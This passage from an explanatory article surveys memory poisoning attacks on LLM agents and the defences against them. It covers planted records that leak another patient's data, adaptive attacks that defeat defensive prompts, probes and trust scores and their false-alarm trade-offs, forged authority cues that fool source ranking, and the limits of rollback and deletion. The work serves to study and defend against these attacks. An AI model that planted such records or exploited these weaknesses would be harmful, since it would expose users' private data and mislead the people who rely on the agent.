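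True records already in an agent's memory can also provide some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that made a hospital agent return one patient's data when asked about another. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time when the memory was empty, and 6.67% of the time when it already held six true records, two of them about the patient in question. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

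The two models seem to have benefited for different reasons. With GPT-4o mini, the true records mostly kept the planted ones from being selected. With Llama, the planted instruction was still accepted almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples instead. Llama's result is closer to the way people resist a false detail that conflicts with their memory. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

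### Screening and permission to write

Engineers can control what an agent stores, which people can't do with their own memories. Torres and colleagues propose a memory-saving policy with three levels of strictness, along with a screen that checks each record for hidden instructions when the agent retrieves it. They report that these safeguards greatly reduced the success of their email attacks while leaving the agent nearly as useful.

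Defensive instructions to a model can fail against an attacker who adapts to them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four sets of such instructions, one of which they had refined with an automatic optimiser. In one group of tests with the refined set, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false memories and DeepSeek V4 stored 0.4%. Against an adapted attack, the rates rose to 64.6% and 21.8%. A defence tested only against old attacks may therefore look much safer than it is.

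Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. The probes scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every poisoned document ranks above every clean one. As few as 125 documents were enough to train them.

That is a strong result, but even a probe with a high score can raise mostly false alarms when poisoned documents are rare. If one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a probe catches 95% of poisoned documents but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged document would deprive the agent of a lot of legitimate information, while asking the user each time might teach them to ignore the question.

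Sunil and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave each record a trust score. Their system could reject every record if the threshold was strict, and it missed subtle attacks if the threshold was loose. The scores also fall as records age, which reduces trust in accurate old records as well as poisoned ones. In Ben's case, the number from the manual would lose trust before the newer number from the counterfeit site.

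Ranking records by their apparent origin has a related weakness. Shen and colleagues describe ConflictRAG, which ranks conflicting sources by criteria such as authority and recency. It takes these from the text itself, so an attacker can write text that sounds authoritative and give it a recent date. Other systems they describe attach a cryptographic signature to each write or tie a record's authority to its origin. Signatures and origins are harder to forge, but checking them can't detect that a genuine policy has been withdrawn since it was stored.

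### Undoing a bad write

If an engineer knows when a false record entered the store, the simplest remedy is a rollback, which restores a copy from before that date. Nobody can return Anna's memory to its state before she met the neighbour. A rollback also removes every true record stored since then, so the longer a false record goes unnoticed, the more true records are lost. An unalterable log like TierMem's could reduce this loss, because an engineer could rebuild the later notes from it and leave out the poisoned passages. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this use.

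Deleting only the false record preserves the rest of the memory, but may leave conclusions that the agent drew from that record. Shen and colleagues measured this problem with Graphiti. When an agent had acted on the outdated policy, the researchers saved its decision as a new record and gave related tasks to other agents. The filter that had reduced unsafe actions to zero now removed the old policy but not the decision based on it. Agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of the first set of later tasks and 83.1% of the third.

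The rates were much lower, between 7.5% and 12.8%, when Graphiti's own memory writer selected which decisions to store. It stored only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as out of date. An application that logs every decision would have rates closer to the first result.

A system can find such records only if it notes what each one came from. LinEra does this, although its method can erase far more than the false conclusions. Without links between records, an engineer who deletes the false support number from Ben's assistant could easily miss a later note saying that Ben had called "the manufacturer" and should use the same number next time.
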